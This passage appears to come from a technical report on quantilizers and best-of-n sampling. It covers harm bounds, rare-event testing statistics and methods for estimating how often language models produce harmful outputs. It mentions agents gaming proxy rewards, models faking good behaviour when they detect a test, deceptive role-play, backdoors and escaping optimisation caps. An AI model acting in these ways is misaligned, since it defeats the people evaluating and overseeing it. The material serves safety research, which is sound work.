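The last row is the main concern if the scorer can be fooled, since outputs that exploit its errors tend to get the highest scores. One could also discard the top and keep, for example, ranks 0.85 to 0.95. The cap would still be 10, the mean rank would drop to 0.90, and the highest-scoring outputs would never appear. Altair (2023) asked why the standard design does not do this, in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* According to a reply, the standard quantilizer maximises a lower bound on true usefulness under a particular assumption about the scorer's errors. If the errors grow faster toward the top than that assumption allows, cutting off the top can be better.

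### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

The inequality for expected cost requires that costs are never negative. A negative hidden cost is a hidden benefit, something good that the score does not measure. Suppose 90% of outputs have a hidden benefit of 1, and the highest-scoring 10% have a hidden cost of 9. The base distribution's average hidden cost is then zero. A 0.1-quantilizer picks only from the top tenth, so its expected hidden cost is 9, but the inequality would limit it to ten times zero, which is zero.

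MIRI's announcement lists this as a known weakness: quantilizers do badly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low value. Carey works out what remains of the guarantee. In this analysis an agent's true performance is an explicit reward, which it can see, plus an implicit reward, which it can't. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and their average implicit reward is at least −k. The result depends on what values the implicit reward can take:

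- If it can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some limit c, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its expected implicit reward is at least −k/q − (1 − q)c/q. With c = 0 this is Taylor's theorem, and with k = 0, q = 0.1 and c = 1 it gives the loss of 9 in the example.
- If it can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation, depending on the numbers. An optimiser loses at most c and an imitator at most k on average, and nothing between them does better than both.
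- If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

The proof of the last result applies to best-of-n too. Any strategy other than imitation picks some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. If the first action has a huge hidden loss and the second has a hidden benefit that balances it in the demonstrations, the demonstrators' average stays the same, while the strategy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

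This limits what the cap guarantees about net performance, but the factor-of-n bound on the probability of harm still holds, because that probability is an average of zeros and ones, with no negative terms to offset the harms. An operator can't use the theorem to determine whether the benefits of best-of-16 outweigh its harms unless there is a limit on the benefits that offset harms in the average.

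### Carey's three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit.

| Task | Trajectories | Proxy reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean of a one-legged robot | Leaned forward and fell over |
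| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

A trajectory is a recording of one attempt by a human player. In Mountain Car, the true reward was for finishing quickly. In Hopper, it was for staying upright and moving forward. In Video Pinball, it was the game score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent between the bumpers.

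Carey built each quantilizer by sorting the trajectories by proxy reward and training a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as small as 1%. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the trajectories and a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the proxy reward. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement-learning agent in all three tasks.

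The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q did only a little better. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. One of these, Video Pinball, was the only task of the three that met the theorem's conditions, because its hidden reward is a penalty and can never be positive. The paper's abstract is more positive than these results, since it reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

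A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since one percent of 380 trajectories is about four, which is very little for a network to learn pinball from. Carey also notes that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the cap does not strictly apply to them. Best-of-n on a language model avoids both problems because it draws from the base model and returns a draw unchanged. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the danger of optimising a flawed reward, which affected all three optimisers, than about how well selection from a language model would work.

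### Where a safe base distribution would come from

The cap is useful only if the base distribution is already safe. Jermyn considers a language model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person who wants to accomplish a task. Most samples might be harmless, but the prompt also fits a person who only believes they are good. Adding that the person is extremely capable makes the outputs more useful, but also more dangerous when something goes wrong. Changing the prompt this way changes the base distribution itself, so the cap does not limit any resulting increase in harm.

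Jermyn worries more that drawing many samples makes it more likely that one comes from an unusual source, such as the model playing a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant biologist. If its proposal looks brilliant, the scorer will pick it. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer offers little advantage over the model it samples from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

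A commenter under the post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that optimise without a generative model, not to make generative models safer, and only in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task does not need heavy filtering. The commenter also expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than flaws in the training distribution. This seems right for best-of-n on language models. With n = 16, selection can make a harm up to 16 times as likely, whereas the probability of harm can differ by a factor of thousands between two base models, or between two prompts to the same model.

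An agent might also escape the cap by handing its task to an unrestricted optimiser. MIRI's announcement argues that building such an optimiser is itself an action, so a quantilizer will rarely choose it if the base distribution rarely includes it. *Embedded Agency* expresses less confidence about the long run, because a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor.

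### Few bits of selection at a high price

Picking one output in n is log₂ n bits of selection, so picking the better of two is one bit and picking the best of 1,024 is ten. Each additional bit requires twice as many draws. Jermyn argues that quantilizing is therefore unlikely to compete with training a bigger model for longer.

The table shows the exchange rate if scores follow a normal distribution, with mean scores in standard deviations above the base model's average.

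| n, which is also the cap | Bits of selection | Best-of-n | 1/n-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 3.37 |

Going from 10 draws to 1,000 multiplies both the compute and the cap on amplification by 100, but roughly doubles the gain in score. The first few draws add the most score relative to the compute they use and the amount they raise the cap, which favours small n even for an operator who doesn't care about safety.

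The commenter who defended quantilizers suggested reducing the computation by training a second model on the selected outputs, so that it produces them in a single draw. Sessa and colleagues' BOND method does this for best-of-n. A perfect copy of best-of-n would have the same factor-of-n bound, but a trained network makes errors, and the theorem doesn't rule out errors that make a rare output far more than n times as likely.

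### When only harmful outputs score well

The theorem also can't make a quantilizer safe on a task that has no harmless solution. Suppose a user asks a base model to speed up a program. Half of its attempts change nothing, 45% make the program slightly faster, and 4.99% make it much faster by legitimate means. The last 0.01% remove the safety checks and run fastest. A 0.05-quantilizer returns a legitimate, much faster program 99.8% of the time and one without safety checks 0.2% of the time, while a 0.0001-quantilizer always returns one without safety checks.

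Now suppose that no honest method makes the program much faster. Then every choice of q gives either a mediocre program or a dangerous one, and the dangerous one becomes more likely as q shrinks. The cap holds for every q, but no q is both useful and safe. The operator sees only the scores, so they can't easily tell whether such a method exists. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar problem with choosing an acceptable level of risk, which it compares to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it up, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

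Selection works best when harmless outputs with high scores greatly outnumber harmful ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a result of this kind for an agent that moves between states and sees false rewards in a few of them. A household robot, for instance, might see inflated rewards only in the shower. The agent visits every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. Under the paper's assumptions, the average reward it loses gets close to zero when the fraction of corrupt states is small. Operators can sometimes create such conditions by capping the score, as a pass-or-fail test suite does.

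### Google DeepMind's judgement on limited optimisation

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of its safety plans, Google DeepMind considered quantilizers but did not expect their safety benefit to justify the lost performance. It argued that weaker optimisation restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including the many places where stronger optimisation would have done no harm. The survey reports no measurement of this loss and notes that most of the methods it groups with quantilizers remain untested in frontier systems.

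That judgement concerns quantilizing as a replacement for stronger optimisation. An operator who adds best-of-n to a finished language model keeps all the model's abilities and gets the cap without any extra restriction. But developers have usually optimised the model heavily before sampling begins, often with reinforcement learning against imperfect rewards. The base probability therefore already includes the effect of any harmful tendency the model acquired in training.

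## What the bound guarantees when the base probability is unknown

The factor-of-n bound is a relative guarantee, because its limit of np depends on a base probability that has to come from somewhere else. An absolute guarantee would limit the returned probability itself. If an operator wants that probability to stay below a tolerance δ whatever the scorer prefers, the bound ensures this when

p ≤ δ/n.

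For best-of-64 and a tolerance of one in a million, p must be at most one in 64 million. A language model has too many possible outputs for anyone to add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, so developers have to estimate p from samples or argue for a value on other grounds.

### The rule of three and the testing budget

Suppose an evaluator draws N independent outputs from the base model and a judge finds none of them harmful. A model with base probability p passes this test with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The evaluator can reject every value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

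(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/N. This result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. The 95% means that the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time, not that p has a 95% probability of lying below 3/N.

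If none of N independent samples from the base model is harmful, the base probability of a harmful output is at most about 3/N at 95% confidence. The probability that best-of-n returns a harmful output is then at most about 3n/N. To bring this limit down to δ = 10⁻⁶ with n = 64, the evaluator needs N = 3 × 64/10⁻⁶, or 192 million samples with no harmful outputs. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the total rises to about 295 million. A test that allows one harmful output needs about 304 million samples at 95% confidence.

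| Clean tests | 95% limit on p | Limit for best-of-16 | Limit for best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 9.2% | 37% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| 192 million | 1 in 64 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 in a million |

The first two rows match the sizes of public benchmarks that Kaur (2026) examines in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur gives 100,000 independent trials as an example of a feasible maximum. If none of those trials produces a harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is p rather than p/2 fall by at least half only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. The best-of-64 example needs a p nearly 900 times lower.

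The evaluator could instead test the finished system, scorer included. Establishing a limit of one in a million then requires 3 million returned outputs, none of them harmful. Each requires 64 draws, so the model still generates 192 million outputs, but the judge reads only 3 million of them. However, the result holds only for that scorer and that n. If the developer retrains the reward model, the evaluator has to repeat the test, whereas a limit on p stays valid as long as the base model and the prompts stay the same.

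*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower limit on p. The possible outputs for a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the limit is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful outputs found in that tree. The search algorithm uses the model's internal activations to steer toward harmful branches, so it can find a positive lower limit even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful outputs. A lower limit above δ/n shows that a model fails the condition, but this method can't show that a model meets it.

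### Prior beliefs about p

An assessor usually has some information about p before the test. Bayesian statistics represents it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates the prior with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure gives a 95% limit of 0.11%.

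Winkler and colleagues show that several common priors meant to express ignorance lead to very different answers when no events have been observed. For best-of-n, the risk that the returned output is harmful, averaged over an assessor's beliefs about p, is at most n times the average p. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the average p after N clean tests is a/(a + b + N). With a = b = 1, which treats all values of p as equally likely, best-of-64 needs about 64 million clean tests to bring the average risk down to one in a million. With a = b = 0.5, another standard choice, it needs about 32 million, and with a = b = 0.01, only about 640,000.

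Tests cannot show which prior is right for values of p too small for them to detect. Suppose two assessors both think that p is either one in ten billion or one in a million. The first gives the two values equal odds, and the second gives the higher value a probability of 0.1%. They then see 10,000 tests with no harmful output. The first had given this result a probability of 99.5% and the second 99.999%, so it hardly changes either's beliefs. For best-of-64, the first assessor still calculates an average risk of up to 32 in a million, and the second up to 0.07 in a million. If the tolerance is one in a million, the first would find the risk too high and the second would accept it.

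Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using an aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Under their model of complete prior ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. An assessor who accepts a median of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed in that figure before testing.

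Later work on safety-critical software requires less from assessors. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* argues that nobody can realistically state a complete prior, so it starts from a few partial beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives the worst prior consistent with such beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that p is at most one in a billion and has no view about the other 10%. The worst prior places that 10% just above 1/N, where p is large enough to matter but a clean record would still occur about 35% of the time. Even under this prior, 2.7 million clean tests bring the average risk of best-of-64 below one in a million. That is far fewer than 64 million, but the reduction comes from the 90% belief, and testing that belief directly would take 3 billion clean samples.

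For ordinary software, the assessor can also assign some probability to the program having no faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that after a failure-free record, conservative confidence that a future run will be failure-free falls toward this probability as the run gets very long. Language models give almost every output a positive probability, so the assessor can't rely on a similar assumption for them. If p is above zero, confidence that no harmful output will appear falls toward zero as the number of uses grows.

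### Averages over prompts

So far, p has referred to a single prompt. For many prompts, p(x) is the base probability on prompt x, and p̄ is its average over the prompts users send, weighted by how often they send them. The bound also holds on average over prompts, so the probability of a harmful output in a randomly chosen use of best-of-n is at most n × p̄. An evaluator who draws N prompts at random from real traffic and samples one output from the base model for each can apply the rule of three to p̄ unchanged.

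Drawing many outputs for a few prompts does not give the same assurance. If 0.1% of traffic consists of prompts that always produce harm, a test that draws 1,000 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of those harmful prompts. Prompts written from shared templates cause a milder form of this problem. By the standard correction that Kaur applies, clusters of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1 between their results carry less than a third as much information as the same number of independent prompts, so the 192 million tests would need to rise to about 650 million.

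The average can also be low even when one prompt is dangerous. If one prompt in 100 million always produces a harmful output and the rest never do, p̄ is still low enough for the best-of-64 example. Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful output. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 answers one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million draws, and a paraphrase of it 19% of the time. For best-of-16, the limit is 15 in a million for the first wording, but above 100% for the second, so it guarantees nothing there.

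The guarantee on the average fails when the mix of prompts changes. Kaur points out that a clean record on one distribution of prompts sets no limit on harm under another, since all the harm may come from prompts that the first distribution almost never includes. Benchmarks do differ from ordinary traffic. In Kaur's comparison with 9,089 real user queries, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (The comparison did not cover deliberate attacks, which benchmarks may resemble more closely.)

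If no prompt is more than W times as common in deployment as in testing, the returned risk in deployment is at most W × n × p̄. However, W may be very large. When a jailbreak spreads online, a prompt's share of traffic might rise from one in ten million to one in a thousand, which makes W at least 10,000. If an attacker searches for the worst prompt, the risk depends only on the highest p(x) among the prompts the attacker can find.

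For an agent, the prompt includes everything that has happened so far in the task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that start an agent from prepared states partway through a dangerous task. Applying the results to deployment requires their "transport assumption" that the success rates measured in testing are upper limits in deployment after every possible history. The tests do not check this assumption, and limiting the average success rates is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in one deployment in 1,000, and every step of the task succeeds when it holds and fails when it doesn't. Each of two steps, started afresh, succeeds one time in 1,000. If the steps were independent, the agent would complete both once in a million attempts, but it does so once in 1,000.

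### Many uses

Over M uses of best-of-n, the expected number of harmful outputs returned is at most

M × n × p̄.

A service that published all Mn drafts would release Mnp̄ harmful ones on average. Best-of-n publishes only some of those drafts, so it releases at most Mnp̄ harmful outputs on average. This holds even if failures come in clusters, because expected values add up whether or not the uses are independent. The chance of returning at least one harmful output is also at most Mnp̄.

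If each use has a one-in-a-million risk of returning a harmful output, a billion uses would return 1,000 harmful outputs on average. To guarantee an expected number of at most one over M uses, p̄ must be no more than 1/(Mn). By the rule of three, getting p̄ that low requires 3Mn clean tests, which is three times as many drafts as the service will generate over those M uses. For a billion uses of best-of-64, that is 192 billion tests.

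In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) reduce the testing needed by extrapolating. They estimate the base probability on each prompt in a small test set, fit a curve to the ten highest values and extend it to predict the highest value among many more prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Multiplying such a forecast by n gives an estimated limit for best-of-n. But they tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. The curve would also miss a harm with a separate cause, such as a backdoor triggered by a specific phrase, if no test prompt contained that phrase.

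### Harm that tests do not count

The rule of three limits only the probability of harm that the judge recognises. If the judge detects a fraction s of harmful outputs, a clean record over N samples limits s × p to 3/N, so the limit on p becomes 3/(sN). A judge that detects half of the harmful outputs therefore needs twice as many samples to give the same limit. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, such as a well-hidden flaw in a program, the tests will find none of it, however common it is. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system can produce harm that evades detection. The factor-of-n bound still applies to these outputs, but the tests provide no value of p to multiply by n.

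False alarms are a practical burden at this scale. A judge that wrongly flags one in a million harmless outputs would raise about 192 false alarms in 192 million tests, and people would have to examine each one.

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it can pass any number of them and still have a high p in use. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, partly addresses this by using the new model to replay past user conversations. Signs that the model suspected a test were about as common in these replays as in real use. But OpenAI says the method is representative only of risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic, and a harm that occurs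 once in 64 million outputs is probably rarer than that.

### Whether a relative guarantee is worth having

The bound is useful because it makes the safety argument independent of the scorer. If an operator has good evidence about p̄, the limit of np̄ still holds when they replace the reward model or discover that it has been favouring harmful outputs. Results from testing the finished system are not guaranteed to hold after the scorer changes.

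The relative form also suits a model with a long record of use. Suppose a model has answered a billion queries, drawing one response for each, and nobody has found a catastrophic answer. For catastrophes that people would have noticed, the rule of three puts p̄ below 3 in a billion on that traffic. If the operator switches to best-of-16, the limit becomes 48 in a billion. A regulator who had accepted the original service would know, without another test, how much worse the new one could be.

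Critics can object that this moves the problem to the base model, which must already be safe, just as a quantilizer's base distribution must. Training a model to imitate trustworthy people doesn't fully solve this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents that must stay close, in KL divergence, to a learned imitation of a trusted person. Staying close to the imitation is a weaker restriction than staying close to the person, because it rules out only what the evidence shows the person would never do. Its proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure, which may require continuing human oversight.

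A similar gap affects best-of-n. If the model were at most c times as likely as the people it imitates to produce any given output, best-of-n would be at most cn times as likely as those people to produce it. Sampling cannot establish c for outputs that neither the people nor the model has yet produced.

The objection is strongest for catastrophes that must be rarer than any feasible test can confirm. For more common harms, the bound gives usable figures. For example, after 30,000 tests with no harmful outputs, the probability that best-of-16 returns a harmful output is at most 0.16%.

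For the rarest harms, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that no program needs such extreme reliability. They cite a guideline for the British nuclear industry under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. An operator of best-of-n can do something similar by adding a separate check on returned outputs. The factor-of-n bound also applies to outputs that are harmful and pass the check. If the check misses one in 1,000 of the base model's harmful outputs, the base probability of such outputs is p/1,000. The tolerance of one in a million for best-of-64 then requires p to be at most one in 64,000, which takes 192,000 clean tests instead of 192 million. The operator also needs evidence for the miss rate, which is hard to measure because harmful outputs are rare.

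## Measurements of how often models produce rare harmful outputs

An operator needs an estimate of p to use the factor-of-n bound. Counting harmful outputs works well when about one output in a thousand is harmful. For rarer harms, researchers either sample from an altered model that produces the harm more often or extrapolate from harms they can count.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues took their 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and left out its jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 and, for comparison, one answer by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

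| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five models had undergone safety training, and four look nearly harmless under greedy decoding. Which model looks safer can depend on how many answers are sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests once the sample passed about 1,000 answers per request.

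These shares give only a rough idea of p. One harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any p between about 2.5 in a million and 5.6 in 10,000. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to 82% of the requests, but by the rule of three, p for each of those requests could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Best-of-16 could then return a harmful answer to such a request up to 0.48% of the time.

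Estimating p by counting also takes more samples as p falls. For a standard error of 10% of p, an evaluator needs about 100/p samples, or a million when p is one in 10,000.

### Importance sampling

To reduce this cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from a less safe version of the model, called the proposal, and then correct for the difference between the two models. The method has four steps:

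1. Alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. The altered model is the proposal.
2. Draw k answers from the proposal and have the judge mark each one as harmful or harmless.
3. For each harmful answer, divide its probability under the original model by its probability under the proposal. This is the likelihood ratio.
4. Add up the likelihood ratios of the harmful answers and divide by k.

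Write r(y) for the proposal's probability of an answer y, and let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because r(y) cancels:

Σ r(y) × h(y) × π(y)/r(y) = Σ h(y) × π(y) = p.

The proposal must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original model can produce.

Suppose the original model has one harmful answer, with probability one in a million, and the proposal gives that answer 10% of the time. In 1,000 draws from the proposal, the answer appears about 100 times, each time with a likelihood ratio of one in 100,000. The ratios add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct p of one in a million. Sampling from the original model would take a million draws on average to produce the answer once.

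The method can give a very inaccurate estimate if the proposal rarely produces some kind of harm. Suppose the original model gives another harmful answer with a probability of nine in a million, but the proposal gives it only once in a million draws. The true p is now ten in a million. A run of 1,000 draws has about a 99.9% chance of missing this answer, in which case the estimate will be close to one in a million. If the run includes the answer, the estimate will be about 0.9%. These estimates average out to the true p, but an evaluator who runs the method once will almost certainly get an estimate, and therefore a limit of np, that is about ten times too low.

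Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the proposal close to the original model. They can blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the proposal write the start of an answer and the original model finish it. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests and apply them to all the requests. The resulting estimates match the counts from brute-force sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000.

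That comparison leaves out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers, so it supports the method only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 samples.

If the saving held for much rarer harms, the 192 million clean tests in the earlier best-of-64 example might fall to between 10 and 19 million. But the rule of three does not apply to draws from a proposal. If none of those draws is harmful, p may be tiny, or the proposal may not produce the right kind of harm.

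### The effect of rewording a request

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases kept the meaning and were not designed to defeat the model's safeguards, yet they often changed the estimated p by several orders of magnitude. For the question about gender, the estimated p for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with one of the paraphrases.

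A direct count supports this result. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated p. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Because p varies so much between wordings, Angell and colleagues also use a sample of test prompts to estimate the highest p among new prompts. If a fraction F of the test prompts have a p below some threshold, the chance that N new prompts from the same source all fall below it is about F^N. With F = 99.9% and N = 1,000, that chance is 37%. They tested this method on the paraphrases, using 30% of them to predict the highest p among the rest. The predictions were close, but the method cannot predict a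 p higher than the highest in the test set.

### Extrapolating to the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the test set with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. For harmful behaviour, this is the base probability p(x).

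They convert each p(x) to a score, −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises with p(x). For many distributions, the fraction S of prompts that score above a high value ψ then approximately follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to smaller fractions. To forecast the highest score among 100,000 prompts, they find the ψ at which S is one in 100,000.

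The line implies that −ln p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase. If the highest p among 100 prompts is 10⁻⁸, then the highest is about 10⁻⁶ among 1,000 prompts, one in 32,000 among 10,000, and one in 2,400 among 100,000. Sampling one answer to each of the first 100 prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful outputs.

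The main experiment used 100,000 machine-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

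Underestimates are the dangerous errors for best-of-n, because the true risk can then exceed n times the forecast. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Multiplying every forecast by ten would eliminate many of these underestimates, but not those that were more than ten times too low.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. That probability excludes other answers that give the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those containing a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, but that many answers per request is too few to measure a p far below one in 500.

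The extrapolation can also miss a harm with a separate cause, such as a backdoor, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for how likely this is. If a fraction ε of prompts is of a separate, more dangerous kind, the probability that m test prompts include none of them but N deployment prompts include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If the fraction of unusual prompts, ε, is one in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 test prompts include none of them and a million deployment prompts include at least one. The line fitted to the test results would therefore almost certainly describe only the ordinary prompts.

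### How p varies across requests

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how the share of requests with at least one harmful answer grows with the number of attempts. (In their title, "Best-of-N" means trying N times until one attempt succeeds, with no scorer choosing among the answers.)

If every request had the same p, the share with no harmful answer after N attempts would be (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. In practice, some requests have a much higher p than others. Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives, for large N, a share with no harmful answer of about

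[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. This falls much more slowly than an exponential, because after many attempts the requests that remain are mostly those with a very small p. A smaller α means more such requests.

One of the paper's simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average p of 9.1%. After 1,000 attempts, about 11% of requests would still have no harmful answer. If p were 9.1% for every request, nearly all of them would have produced at least one harmful answer by then.

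The researchers tested the forecasting model on 159 harmful requests, using two language models, two judges and several kinds of adversarial prompt. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would produce at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that uses each request's observed rate as its true rate. The baseline therefore predicts that a request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts will never produce one.

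The same beta model can tighten the limit for best-of-n, since it gives the chance that at least one of the n draws is harmful. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the union bound for best-of-16 is 145%, which rules nothing out, but the beta model gives a limit of 49%. This calculation needs values of p for fixed prompts. Feng and colleagues' attempts can also vary the prompt, so their fitted values can't be used here directly.

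A good fit over 1,000 attempts also reveals little about very rare harms. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a p of one in a million from zero, so the lower end of the fitted distribution depends on its assumed shape. In these experiments, between 72% and 100% of requests had produced a harmful answer after 1,000 attempts, so the distribution was fitted mostly to common failures.

### Estimates down to one in a billion

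Work on much smaller probabilities has mostly used artificial events in small models, whose true rates researchers can find by brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave random strings of tokens to models with one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token became the top prediction. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

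Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method, and both did better than plain sampling. One searches for inputs that make the model produce the rare token and corrects for the search by importance sampling. The other splits each recorded internal activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it requires finding an input that produces the token. This would be infeasible for a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, even though the probability of a given hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

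The models in this work always output their top prediction, so the randomness comes only from the inputs. With a fixed prompt, all n candidates would be identical and selection would have no effect. The experiments therefore test estimation methods but do not measure a probability p that best-of-n could amplify.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero, while the method based on recombined activations tended to overestimate. An overestimate of p still gives a valid limit for best-of-n, but an estimate of zero does not. Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if a tenth of the cases that reach each of six steps pass it, the final event has a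 probability of one in a million. Multilevel splitting reduced the bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. The benchmark's ground-truth rates are also uncertain for such rare tokens, since a rate of one in a billion is based on about four observed cases.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study random outputs for a fixed prompt, which is the case that matters for best-of-n. They adjust the model's weights to build a proposal distribution that produces the event more often, without needing examples of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events such as the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method used on average over 800 times less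 computation than plain sampling, including the computation needed to build the proposal.

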